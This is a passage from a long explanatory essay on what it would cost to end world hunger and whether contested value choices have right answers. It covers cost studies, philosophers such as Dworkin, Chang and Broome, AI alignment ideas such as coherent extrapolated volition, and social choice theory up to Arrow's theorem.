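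The estimates are also not fully independent. The economist David Laborde worked on three of these studies and on the review by Fan and colleagues, so agreement among the estimates would be weaker evidence than agreement among studies by unrelated researchers. Fan and colleagues add that such models make too many simplifications for anyone to calculate a statistical margin of error.

### Annual sums, totals and trillions

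All the figures in the table are annual averages and come on top of existing spending. Donors were already spending $12 billion a year on food security when Ceres2030 recommended that they spend $14 billion more, which would have brought their total to $26 billion a year.

Reviewers multiply the same annual figure by different numbers of years, so their totals differ. The $33 billion a year from Ceres2030 becomes $330 billion over 10 years in a technical note from the Shamba Centre, $363 billion over 11 years in FAO's *The cost of policies and interventions to end hunger and malnutrition*, part of the UN's 2024 hunger report, and $396 billion over 12 years in the study by von Braun and colleagues.

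The Shamba Centre published the technical note, *Modelling the additional investment needed to end hunger* (El Harty and Smaller, 2024), on its own website. Carin Smaller, a co-author of the 2016 and 2020 studies, is the centre's co-founder and executive director. The note reviews eight reports whose totals run from $86 billion to over $4 trillion, and its main finding is that they fall into two groups. Five cover only the targets of SDG 2, with totals of up to about $780 billion. The other three have totals in the trillions because they also cover either ending poverty or rebuilding the whole food system, with less waste, healthier diets and better protection for nature.

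A healthy diet is a far more demanding goal than enough calories. According to InterAcademy Partnership's *FAO report examines the high cost of healthy diets*, about 2.7 billion people cannot afford one, more than four times the 645 million who are undernourished. A 2023 study by Laborde and the FAO's Máximo Torero included this goal, and reviewers disagree about what reaching it would cost. El Harty and Smaller give $680 billion a year, or just over $4 trillion in all, while FAO gives $1.4 trillion a year and $15.4 trillion in all. The larger annual figure matches von Braun and colleagues' estimate for closing the income gap for everyone who can't afford a healthy diet.

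### Holding the goal fixed

Different goals don't fully explain why the cost estimates differ. Two of the studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed set nearly the same limit on hunger, 5 percent of the population, yet one put the cost at $11 billion a year and the other at $52 billion. The lower estimate comes from the 2016 study. The higher one comes from IFPRI's IMPACT model of world agriculture and covers spending on crop research, irrigation and roads. Even with that spending, the model projected that hunger would still threaten roughly one person in ten in Eastern and Central Africa.

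Much of this gap probably comes from the policies that each study considered. A plan limited to improving farming has to reach the hungriest families by making food cheaper and farms more productive across whole regions, while a plan that includes food stamps can reach those families directly. Both figures can therefore be right, since a $52 billion plan may exist alongside a cheaper one. But the studies also differ on facts, because the IMPACT researchers accounted for the damage that climate change will do to harvests and the 2016 team did not.

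The cost of ending hunger can depend heavily on the method. An appendix to *Achieving Zero Hunger* estimates the cost of doing it by economic growth alone, with investment across whole economies until nearly everyone could buy enough food. The total is $1,484 billion a year, more than five times the cost of the agencies' main plan. It includes $14 billion in transfers for the poorest 5 percent, whom the agencies expected growth to leave behind.

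Estimates of the cost of ending hunger completely range from $63 billion a year, in a variant of Ceres2030, to the UN agencies' $265 billion, with von Braun and colleagues at $93 billion. They differ partly because the UN agencies count private investment and Ceres2030 does not, although its main plan would draw in another $52 billion a year of it. The studies also start in different years, and the UN agencies' figure includes the cost of ending extreme poverty.

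Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in forecasts. El Harty and Smaller found that the reports' forecasts ranged from 475 million to 700 million hungry people in 2030 if nothing changed, and that the forecasts in two reports published in 2019 differed by over 100 million. Some forecasts were based on much more global warming than others. They consider these baseline forecasts the biggest problem and want everyone to use the UN's published projections. That would make the estimates easier to compare, but any error in the projections would affect all of them.

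Comparisons within a single study or model are cleaner, because the researchers can change one thing and leave most of the rest alone.

| What changes | Goal or facts | Effect on the extra cost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no hunger instead of 3% | Goal | $33 billion to $63 billion a year | Laborde and colleagues, 2020 |
| Drop the targets for farm incomes and emissions | Goal | $14 billion to about $12 billion a year, donors only | Von Braun and colleagues |
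| Reach 700 million people by 2030 instead of 500 million | Goal | $27 billion to $93 billion a year | Von Braun and colleagues |
| Reach 700 million by 2040 instead of 2030 | Goal | $93 billion to $21 billion a year | Von Braun and colleagues |
| Replace the forecasts of 2020 with the world as it was in 2023 | Facts | $143 billion to $222 billion in total, donors only | Von Braun and colleagues |
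| Start in 2024 instead of 2018, with the deadline still 2030 | Facts | $222 billion to $541 billion in total, donors only | Von Braun and colleagues |

The annual cost depends heavily on both the goal and the facts. Extending the deadline by ten years cuts it by more than three-quarters, but dropping two targets barely changes it. The pandemic, new wars and gloomier forecasts raised the cost by more than half, and the late start then more than doubled it. The late start is a fact, since the lost years can't be recovered, but it adds so much to the cost only because the deadline is still 2030.

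A short deadline rules out some of the best investments. Von Braun and colleagues estimate that crop research, advice to farmers and small-scale irrigation in Africa could together lift 392 million people out of hunger for under $8 billion a year, but these work too slowly to meet a 2030 deadline. Over a longer period, early investments can also pay for later ones. A government may have to buy a family's first goat, but the family can buy the next with what it earns from the first. With six years left, most of the money has to go directly to people as food and cash, and spending it quickly pushes up wages and prices.

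Waiting until 2040 to end hunger would cut the total cost from $512 billion to $223 billion, and would also lower the annual cost. Von Braun and colleagues do not recommend waiting, because many people would stay hungry for up to ten years longer. Whether the saving justifies the delay depends on how much weight one gives to those extra years of hunger.

The $93 billion also depends heavily on one uncertain fact. Von Braun and colleagues' list for 2030 starts with digital market information for farmers, at $29 a year for each person lifted out of hunger, and goes on to larger welfare programmes, school meals and emergency aid at around $50. The first seven measures would reach 578 million people for $39 billion a year. The last and dearest is a world trade agreement that governments have been discussing since 2001, at $630 a person. It accounts for $69 billion of the $117 billion a year that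 all ten measures would cost. (The headline figure of $93 billion comes from the same list, by a formula that averages the costs of neighbouring measures.)

Nobody has observed what this agreement would cost, so the researchers assumed that adjusting to it would cost 5 percent of the yearly economic gains. If the true share were 2.5 percent, the total cost of the ten measures would fall by $34 billion. The researchers also added up the people each measure would help, although the same family might receive both school meals and emergency aid. They acknowledge that such overlaps make the result uncertain.

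As a check, they reran the model behind Ceres2030, with its 3 percent limit, and got $90 billion a year, which they describe as close to the $93 billion. The match is weaker than it looks because the $90 billion appears to be only the donors' share, while the $93 billion covers everyone's spending.

### The case that only the will to pay is missing

Many people who work on hunger would say that these differences hardly matter, because we already know how to feed people and the rich won't pay for it. The three UN agencies noted that $265 billion a year was only 0.3 percent of projected world income, and called their plan affordable "provided that strong political will exists". Smaller calls ending hunger "quite an affordable goal" in *Economist Impact report on ending hunger* (Mouyal, 2023).

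UN News' *Ending world hunger costs less than 1% of military spending* (2025) compares the $93 billion a year needed to end hunger with the $21.9 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces over the past decade. The figure in the title therefore divides one year's cost by ten years' spending. The annual share is about 4 percent, which is still small enough to support the argument.

The spread of the estimates doesn't weaken this argument much either. A parliament doesn't need to know which estimate is best to conclude that the world could afford any of the plans in the first table. But a plan the world can afford may still be too expensive for some countries. Under Ceres2030, for example, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan would depend on donors for more than 90 percent of their public budgets.

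Governments' record also supports the charge that they lack the will to end hunger. In 2015 the G7 group of rich democracies promised to lift 500 million people out of hunger and malnutrition by 2030. A 2020 study estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year. The G7 countries increased their aid for food and rural development and repeated the promise in 2022, but by 2024 von Braun and colleagues estimated that keeping it would cost $27 billion a year.

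A related claim is that hunger is a problem of distribution, because the world already has enough food. The UN agencies' projections support this. They expected poorer countries to have an average of 2,857 kilocalories per person per day in 2030, including some that would go to waste. That is far above the minimum of roughly 1,900 that the FAO used for China, yet the agencies still expected about 650 million people to be undernourished. The price of the growth-only plan also supports the claim, since directing income to poor people costs far less than raising everyone's income until the poorest have enough. But redistribution still costs money, and somebody has to find the families and get the money or food to them.

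### Elon Musk and the $6.6 billion plan

In October 2021, David Beasley, then head of the World Food Programme, asked American billionaires for a one-time gift of $6 billion to help 42 million people who would otherwise die. "It's not complicated," he said, according to CBS News. Some accounts soon overstated what the money would do. The World Economic Forum's *The UN tells Elon Musk how his money could end world hunger* (2021) reports that Beasley said 2 percent of Musk's wealth could end world hunger.

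Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, replied on Twitter that if the WFP could describe "exactly how $6B will solve world hunger", he would sell Tesla stock and pay for it. The agency said the money would not solve world hunger, according to International Business Times' *UN Food Program Asks Elon Musk To Pay Part Of $6.6B*. Beasley still published a plan in November.

The plan would give 42 million people in 43 countries one meal a day for a year, at an average of 43 cents a meal. WFP divided the $6.6 billion into $3.5 billion for food and its delivery, $2 billion for cash and vouchers where markets still worked, $700 million for running the programmes in each country, and $400 million for coordination and auditing. The total matches the cost per meal, since 42.028 million people times 365 meals times $0.43 comes to $6.596 billion.

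Beasley had a good plan for keeping these people alive for a year. He had named the countries, counted the people and priced the meals, and he mainly lacked the money. Musk had asked about a different goal, ending world hunger, and $6 billion would not achieve that. World Food Program USA, the charity that raises money for the agency in the United States, said so in the title of *$6.6 Billion Dollars Won't End World Hunger*. But that was a poor reason for refusing to pay, since saving 42 million people is worth doing even if hunger continues elsewhere.

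Beasley also made a broader moral case. With $400 trillion of wealth in the world, he said, "shame on us that we let a single child die of hunger" (Common Dreams, *UN Food Chief Details How Mega-Rich Like Elon Musk Could Spend Just*, 2021).

### Feeding people and removing the causes

Beasley's plan would feed people for a year, after which they would still need food. WFP's *Assisting 42 Million People on the Edge of Famine* (2021) calls the request one-time, but also says that governments had paid to avert famine the year before, when the agency expected the pandemic to end soon. Hunger did not fall back as the agency had hoped. According to UN News, the WFP expected 318 million people to face crisis levels of hunger or worse in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2019.

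Giving one meal a day to all 645 million people whom the FAO counts as undernourished would cost about $101 billion a year at 43 cents a meal, and the meals would have to continue for as long as those people could not feed themselves. Much of the $93 billion plan has the same limitation. Von Braun and colleagues say its quick measures, which mainly give people food or money, lack "sustainability and economic efficiency". Their 2030 target might therefore be met that year but missed soon after the aid stopped.

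Relief can also address some of the causes of hunger. The UN agencies argue that people who eat better can work more, and that poor families save and invest part of the cash they receive. A child who avoids severe malnutrition may earn more as an adult. But household savings and investment can't end a war, and World Food Program USA named conflict as a driver of the famine risk in 2021. The WFP's budget included armed escorts for its trucks, but the money could not end a siege.

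None of the measures the economists priced would stop a war. The UN agencies called their transfers and investments "necessary, but not sufficient", because the spending also needs political stability and good policies. The 2016 study left out land and tax reform because their effects were too hard to cost, so they could not appear in its recommendations. Ceres2030's *The Cost Model* says the project also left out some countries for lack of usable data.

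The claim that hunger is a problem of will is more useful when it means only that rich countries could pay for far more food and farm investment than they do. The cost studies strongly support that narrower claim, but they do not show that the money would end hunger where armed groups keep food out. Wars could also be called a matter of will, since generals could choose to stop fighting and landowners could choose to accept reform, but in that sense so is nearly any problem that people could solve by behaving differently.

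## Whether contested values have right answers

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on hunger and must choose between two proposals. Relief would spare 600,000 people one year of hunger each, starting now. Research into drought-resistant sorghum would prevent 1.5 million years of hunger, but the benefits would not begin for 15 years. Suppose also that everyone involved accepts these invented figures, so another survey or trial would not help. The director still has to decide how much a year of hunger now matters compared with a year of hunger later. Relief is better if one present year counts for more than 2.5 future ones (1.5 million ÷ 600,000), and research is better if it counts for less.

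Each side has a good case. People who are hungry now cannot wait for the sorghum research. The people it would help are more numerous, will be just as hungry, and are not at fault for coming later. The director's choice, like that of the relief officer with ten tonnes of grain, has a right answer only if there is a correct weight to give each group's claim.

### Dworkin's hard cases

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended right answers in law, where trained people disagree every day. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tim later refuses to honour it. Few of the legislators had thought about Sundays, and the public is split on whether signing on one is sacrilegious. Dworkin maintains that the question of whether the contract is valid may well have a right answer, just as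 Richard III either murdered the princes or did not, even if historians never find out.

But what could make one answer true if lawyers still disagree once they know all the ordinary facts? Dworkin replies by describing a game in which readers debate questions that Dickens left open in *David Copperfield*, such as whether David had a sexual relationship with his friend Steerforth. Players may assert something about David if it fits the rest of the novel better than its denial does. They cannot prove their claims by experiment, but they give reasons, recognise good reasons on the other side, and often agree. Even a sceptic who starts out certain that no answer is better than another will probably form a view after playing for a while.

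On Dworkin's account, the right legal answer follows from the best justification of the existing law. A justification does well if it fits most of the settled rules and comes close to capturing the rights people really have. Dworkin thought that ties on fit would be "so rare as to be exotic" in a mature legal system, and political morality would break most of them. He had earlier invented a judge, Hercules, to show how this would work. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, describes Hercules as an ideal judge with ample time to study the law, who would always reach the right answer even though ordinary judges may not.

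Dworkin's main opponent was the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that legal rules do not settle borderline cases. According to Oxford Law Blogs, Hart held that officials in such cases cannot proceed as if there were "one uniquely correct answer to be found" and have to look for a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

According to Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, Dworkin's legal theory depends on there being one right answer to most questions of value. On that view, the foundation's choice should have one too. Dworkin's own examples give some reason to doubt that it does. He grants that there is no right answer to whether David Copperfield had type-A blood, because nothing in the novel bears on it, and that such gaps are more common in novels with less detail. The foundation has much less to work from than a supreme court, which can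 draw on centuries of statutes and rulings. The nearest thing it has to a shared text, SDG 2, is ambiguous because it includes both ending hunger by 2030 and increasing investment in agricultural research.

Whether a question has a single right answer also depends on its form. Lawyers treat a contract as either valid or invalid, but Dworkin accepts that when a statute allows a prison sentence of three to five years, a judge may have no duty to impose either the longest or the shortest. Dividing $100 million between relief and research is more like choosing a prison sentence than ruling on a contract. Even Hercules, Dworkin's imagined ideal judge, might conclude that several divisions are permissible.

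Dworkin finds it hard to see how two rival ideas of equal respect could be exactly tied, but he concedes that there might be no right answer because of some "indeterminacy or incommensurability in moral theory".

### Ideal observers

Some philosophers define the right answer as the judgement of someone better placed than we are. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine what everyone is going through. The observer has no stake in the outcome, is free of partisan passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Such an observer would picture a child who goes hungry in 2045 as clearly as one who goes hungry tonight. This would remove a common but poor reason for preferring relief, which is that people in the future are hard to imagine.

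The word "any" makes the theory demanding, because if one ideal observer would favour relief and another research, neither proposal is better by Firth's definition. The American philosopher Richard Brandt, who developed a related theory, doubted that such observers would always agree. He had studied the Hopi people of Arizona, whose children often killed captive birds in rough games without adults objecting. Brandt looked for a difference in factual belief that would explain the adults' attitude, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. If he was right, two people can know the same facts and still react differently.

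Firth could secure agreement by adding more qualities to the observer, but each addition risks building in the answer. A patient observer will lean towards research, and one with compassion for people in immediate danger will lean towards relief.

Even a single ideal observer might have no preference. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and looking after his mother. Wang argues that the choice would stay hard even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him.

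### Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes what people ask for from their "volition", which is what they would choose if they knew the facts. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is box B. The paper proposes that a very advanced AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had become the people they hope to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI would act only where those choices agree.

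Even one person's wishes can conflict. If chance events would determine whether the foundation's director ended up favouring relief or research, her volition has what Yudkowsky calls spread. If she would regret either choice after making it, her volition is muddled. It may also be so distant from her present views that she would not understand it. Across humanity, coherence requires strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. In Yudkowsky's account, a firm preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. He also requires more agreement for steering the world towards a specific outcome than for preventing one.

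Preventing famine would probably pass this test, since few people who understood famine would want others to starve. People would be much less likely to agree on how much weight to give present hunger. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, says that an AI should leave alone matters on which people's wishes don't cohere, such as pizza toppings. This works for pizza because people can choose their own toppings, but it doesn't work for the foundation because keeping the money in the bank also leaves people hungry.

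Another example from Arbital fits better. Two people want different kinds of juice, and a helper can bring only one. If no juice would please both, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. This may be a decent way to treat people who disagree, but nobody learns from the coin toss which juice is better.

The theory behind the proposal also allows more than one right answer. Arbital identifies what is right, for a given speaker, with that speaker's own extrapolated volition, and describes a match among everyone's volitions as unlikely. Under this definition, one donor could be right to favor relief and another right to favor research. Arbital describes a hope that they could still agree on the method, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to trust experiments. But experiments measure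 a mass the electron already has, whereas here the method defines the answer.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle, to illustrate how far values shift with knowledge and culture. If people's final values also depend on the order in which they learn things, somebody has to choose that order, and the result would partly reflect their choice, much as the order of Simon's design steps shaped the house.

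### Goods with no common measure

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin rejected the belief that all genuine values can be reconciled. He thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, that they conflict, and that choosing between them can involve a real loss. *The Specification Trap* (2025) summarises Berlin as claiming that no common measure can rank such values, and infers that no consistent utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) could represent human values completely. Berlin still thought that some acts are wrong, and would not have taken seriously any view that allowed a ruler to starve a province for amusement.

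Relief and research both reduce hunger, but many people favour them for different kinds of reasons: relief because they believe in a duty to rescue someone in danger, and research because it does more good in total or because they believe in fairness to later generations. The weight of 2.5 converts one kind of reason into the other, and Berlin would have doubted that any conversion rate is correct.

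The lack of a common scale does not by itself rule out right answers. The American philosopher Ruth Chang points out in *Hard Choices* (2017) that no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet it is obvious which adds more to a life. Similarly, the sorghum research is better than a relief plan that feeds one family, even if no unit measures both. To show that the foundation's question has no right answer, Berlin's followers must also show that neither proposal is better and that the two are not equal.

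Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher who taught at Oxford, defended that claim in 1986. He called options of this kind "incommensurable", a stronger sense of the word than the usual one. He thought that in such cases a person may reasonably take any of several options without making a mistake. He also argued that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Someone who would sell a friend for the right price has not understood friendship. A relief worker might feel the same about leaving a child to starve to equip a laboratory. But the foundation's budget will still favour one group over the other, so the director has to choose even after refusing to compare them.

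### Chang's small-improvement argument

Several philosophers, including Raz, have used a short argument to show that two options can be neither better, worse nor equal. Chang gives a careful version of it. Applied to the foundation, it runs as follows:

1. Relief is neither better nor worse than research, judged by the good that each does for hungry people.
2. The relief agency finds a cheaper trucking company and can now reach 610,000 people. Improved relief is better than the original plan.
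3. Improved relief is still not better than research.
4. If the original plan and research had been equally good, improved relief would be better than research. It is not, so they were not equally good.

So relief was not better than research, worse than it, or equal to it. The fourth step relies on the principle that equals can replace each other in any comparison. For example, if two sacks each weigh exactly 50 kilograms, adding a handful of grain to one makes it heavier than the other. Chang insists on the same standard of comparison throughout, because otherwise the "improvement" might be an improvement only by some other standard.

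Suppose that no exact weight is correct and that a present year of hunger can reasonably count as anything from 2 to 3 future years. Relief then scores between 1.2 and 1.8 million, while research scores 1.5 million. If relief reached 610,000 people instead of 600,000, its range would rise to between 1.22 and 1.83 million, which still includes 1.5 million. If relief could reach 800,000 people, it would score at least 1.6 million and be better than research on every reasonable weight.

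Raz would call such options incomparable. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that they are comparable, but stand in a fourth relation, parity. One reason it gives is the chaining argument. A relief plan that feeds ten people is plainly worse than the sorghum research, so the two are comparable. Feeding one more person surely cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Adding one person at a time eventually gives the plan that feeds 600,000, so that plan must also be comparable with the research. Since it is not better, worse or equal, the two must be on a par.

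Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The paradox of the heap has a similar form. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing grains one by one eventually leaves nothing. *Parity and Comparability* objects that the chaining argument's principle about small differences assumes what Chang has to prove. These are serious objections to parity, but they do not affect the small-improvement argument. If that argument succeeds, the foundation has no best option, whether the proposals are on a par or incomparable.

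Parity makes more difference to how one should choose. Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that incomparability always makes it permissible to toss a coin between options, but parity never does. She thinks people can instead commit to one option, and that the commitment creates a new reason for choosing it. This plausibly describes how someone chooses between becoming a doctor and becoming an architect, but it works less well for the foundation. The director can commit to research, but the people who will go hungry this year have made no such commitment, and hers gives them no reason to accept the result.

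### Vagueness

The British philosopher John Broome thinks comparisons like this are vague. Research is better than a relief plan that feeds ten people and worse than one that feeds ten million. For plans in the middle of that range, Broome holds, it is neither true nor false that relief is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. If he is right, the small-improvement argument fails, because its first and third steps require it to be true that relief is not better.

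Broome's case rests on what he calls the collapsing principle. By this principle, if it is false that research is better than relief, but not false that relief is better than research, then relief has the advantage and is therefore better. Suppose, as Chang does, that for some plans in the middle it is false that either option is better. The edge of that zone is surely blurred, so there should be a plan for which it is false that research is better and unclear whether relief is. But the collapsing principle implies that relief is better, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear. Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague. Other philosophers have proposed counterexamples to the principle.

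Chang replies that drawing a line settles a vague question but not a hard comparison. If we decide to call a man bald when he has fewer than 20,000 hairs, there is nothing left to argue about. If the foundation decides to count a present year of hunger as 2.4 future ones, its staff can still ask whether it decided correctly. A defender of Broome could answer that some vague words matter so much that drawing a line would not settle the question either. People would still argue about when a human life begins or ends after a committee had fixed a date or a test.

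Broome's reply does not help those who believe in a right answer. If he is correct, no fact makes relief better or worse than research, so the question is indeterminate. Chang thinks there is a fact, which is that the two are on a par, but this does not make either one better. The exception is a minority view that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can discover. On that view, one proposal may be better, but people do not know which.

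### Ignorance

Ignorance could produce the same pattern of judgements. Someone who cannot tell by lifting two sacks which is heavier will still be unable to tell after a friend adds a handful of grain to one, even though both sacks have definite weights. Likewise, the director may report that neither proposal seems better, before or after the small improvement, because she cannot tell which one is better.

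Chang answers with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie still does not taste better to you than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so there is no hidden fact for you to miss. Chang then argues that we can often be sure enough about other comparisons too. Someone on the way to work can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen light to keep going, without strictly knowing it. Similarly, a person can be sure enough that neither of two careers is better.

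Chang's dessert example is convincing because a diner is the authority on her own taste. The director is not the same kind of authority on what hungry people are owed, so her confident judgement that neither proposal is better could be wrong, which makes Chang's argument weaker when applied to hunger.

The appeal to ignorance has its own problem, because it assumes that there is an exact correct weight. If that weight were 2.4137, for example, relief would be worse than research if it reached 621,452 people and better if it reached 621,453. Gravity makes one sack heavier than another, but it is hard to say what would make 2.4137 correct and 2.4138 incorrect. Some moral theories supply a figure. A utilitarian who counts every year of hunger equally sets the weight at 1, which makes research clearly better. The foundation's question then has a determinate answer if that form of utilitarianism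 is true, so the dispute becomes whether it is true.

Neither agreement nor disagreement between people proves whether a question about values has a right answer. If everyone alive favoured relief, they might all be neglecting people not yet born, who cannot object. The small-improvement argument does not depend on disagreement between people, since it can apply to one person choosing alone.

### From parity to the limits of AI

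Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's theory to argue that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Machine learning requires an objective function, which scores a system's performance as a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, but when two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal. Goodman infers that no objective function can represent a hard choice, and therefore that AI cannot resolve one. If this is right, then Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was mistaken to hope that solving intelligence would make it possible "to solve everything else".

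The inference fails because the number measures the system's performance, and the system's answers don't have to be numbers. Suppose programmers use the verdicts of a human panel to train a system to sort pairs of aid proposals into "better", "worse", "equal" and "on a par". The objective function could be the share of pairs on which the system and the panel differ. Training lowers this single number, but the system can still answer that a relief proposal and a research proposal are on a par.

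Wang criticises Goodman for not discussing language models, although they became prominent only after Goodman wrote. Wang notes that advanced models can generate a warning that a choice is hard and explain which option does better on which value. He doubts that the models find the choice hard, because he thinks they predict what people would write and weigh no aims of their own. A correct warning with good reasons may still be enough for a foundation that wants advice.

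Wang's own criticism is of agents that choose by optimising. An agent that combines all its aims into one weighted score always finds a winner or a tie. Another common method lists the Pareto-optimal options, those for which no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. This does not single out hard choices, because two options can both be on the list even when choosing between them is very easy. For example, the list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because eating the cake does better on the aim of having cake.

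Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring rules with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when all the rules agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a divided jury. It works in the foundation's case, where a rule that counts a present year of hunger as 2 future ones ranks research higher, and a rule that counts it as 3 ranks relief higher. Raising relief to 610,000 people changes neither ranking. Both rules score two identical plans equally, so the agent can tell a hard choice from an equal one even though each rule gives each plan only a single number.

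The same two rules reproduce the non-transitivity of parity, which Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) expected to be a particular challenge for robots. Original relief is on a par with research, and research is on a par with improved relief, yet both rules rank improved relief above the original. Chang might deny that disagreement between rules captures what parity is, and somebody still has to choose the range from 2 to 3. But the example shows that a machine can calculate with numbers without having to rank everything.

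Goodman has a stronger case when he criticises attempts to infer one reward function from people's choices. If the director picks relief, a program may record that she prefers it, when she thought the two options were on a par and had to pick something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites experiments which found that people have incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the common practice of making people choose between two options without letting them say that they cannot compare them. A system trained on such data might act on a weight of 2.6 that none of those people held. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value.

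The claim that AI cannot "resolve" hard choices also needs qualifying, because if relief and research are on a par, no human can discover which is better either. Goodman answers that people can commit themselves and machines cannot, and Wang agrees that no known AI revises its own aims as freely as people do. These claims about agency may be true, but they do not follow from the use of a single number in training.

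Whether AI *should* make such choices is a question of authority. Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. Researchers have proved that several attractive definitions of fairness cannot, in general, all hold at once. He concludes that the definitions are on a par and that only people may commit to one. But two definitions can conflict even if one is better, just as relief and research can compete for the foundation's $100 million even if one is the better use of it. People may still be entitled to make the choice themselves, because they will live with the result and can hold one another responsible for it.

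Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for a human decision. A foundation usually has time for this, although a self-driving car, as Wang says, often does not. The person who takes over will be no better able than the machine to find a right answer, but may have a better claim to decide.

### Whether anyone could recognise a right answer

A correct weight might exist and still be useless to the foundation. Suppose it is 2.4137, and a very capable AI reports this figure with a long argument. No harvest or survey would turn out differently if the correct weight were 2.6, so the staff could only judge whether the argument persuades them, and a skilled arguer can make a false conclusion persuasive. Similar figures from many systems would be some evidence if the systems had learned from different moral traditions, but much weaker evidence if they had all learned from the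 same books.

Dworkin would say that an answer can be true even if nobody can prove it, and he is right that a lack of proof does not show that there is no answer. But the director cannot tell Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, from a confident judge who is mistaken. She also cannot be sure that there is no answer, because an analyst who finds no winner may have overlooked an argument rather than discovered that the proposals are on a par.

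Analysis can still correct some judgements about values. A director who prefers relief because she believes that crop research never succeeds is like Fred with his boxes, and evidence may change her mind. A director who says that relief is better, but also that all years of hunger matter equally and nothing else counts, contradicts herself, given the figures. A relief plan that reaches 500,000 people is worse than an otherwise identical one that reaches 600,000, however anyone weighs present hunger against future hunger. An analyst can also tell the director that the choice depends only on whether a present year of hunger counts for more than 2.5 future ones, which is a much more precise question than the one she began with.

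People who have gone through all of this may still disagree. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "burdens of judgment" for the reasons that honest and intelligent people disagree. The evidence is complicated, the concepts are vague, and people give different weights to shared considerations, partly because of their life experience. A nurse who has worked through a famine and an agronomist whose family escaped one because of better seed may study the same figures and reach opposite conclusions. Rawls also drew on Isaiah Berlin's point that no society can make room for every value.

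Rawls was asking what citizens can justify to one another, which leaves open whether the nurse or the agronomist is right. He thought it unreasonable to use state power to impose a whole philosophy of life on people who reasonably reject it. A private foundation may act on its director's best judgement, but even if a government found the correct weight, it would still be spending the money of taxpayers who had good reasons to doubt it.

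## Whether a divided public has a common goal

The nurse and the agronomist may each know exactly what they want a government to do about hunger, but the government has to act for them and millions of others. Rittel and Webber wrote that social science had failed to find a "social-welfare function", a rule for working out which decisions would bring a society closest to its best state. They suspected that a diverse society has no objective measure of its overall welfare. In practice, they said, economists and political theorists add up individual choices, although these can add up to something nobody wants, such as air pollution.

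When this complaint appeared in 1973, economists had already studied the problem mathematically for more than twenty years, in a field called social choice theory. Their results support part of the complaint, but also show what a government would have to add to people's rankings to get a usable answer.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Imagine a country that can afford one hunger policy: emergency relief, cash transfers or farm research. Its citizens form three groups of equal size, each with a definite ranking. (Nobody is torn between incommensurable values, which would be a separate difficulty.)

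| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoers, who want help to arrive soon | Relief | Cash | Research |
| Traders, who lose customers when food is free | Cash | Research | Relief |
| Farmers, who want better seed and sell grain to the relief agency | Research | Relief | Cash |

In a vote between relief and cash, relief wins by two to one, with the votes of the churchgoers and farmers. Cash beats research by the same margin, with the votes of the churchgoers and traders. But research also beats relief by two to one, because the traders and farmers prefer it. Each policy therefore loses to one of the others. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

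If parliament votes on two of the policies first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Research wins if the first vote is between relief and cash, and relief wins if the first vote is between cash and research. Whoever sets the agenda therefore chooses the policy, much as the invented province's plan depended on which item each adviser happened to start with. A survey would not help, because every citizen has already ranked all three policies and the clerks have counted the votes correctly.

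### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow, then still a graduate student, asked whether any other voting rule would do better. Earlier writers had examined rules one at a time. Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule should meet and looked for rules that met them. In the modern version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), there are five:

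- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everybody else wants.
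- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

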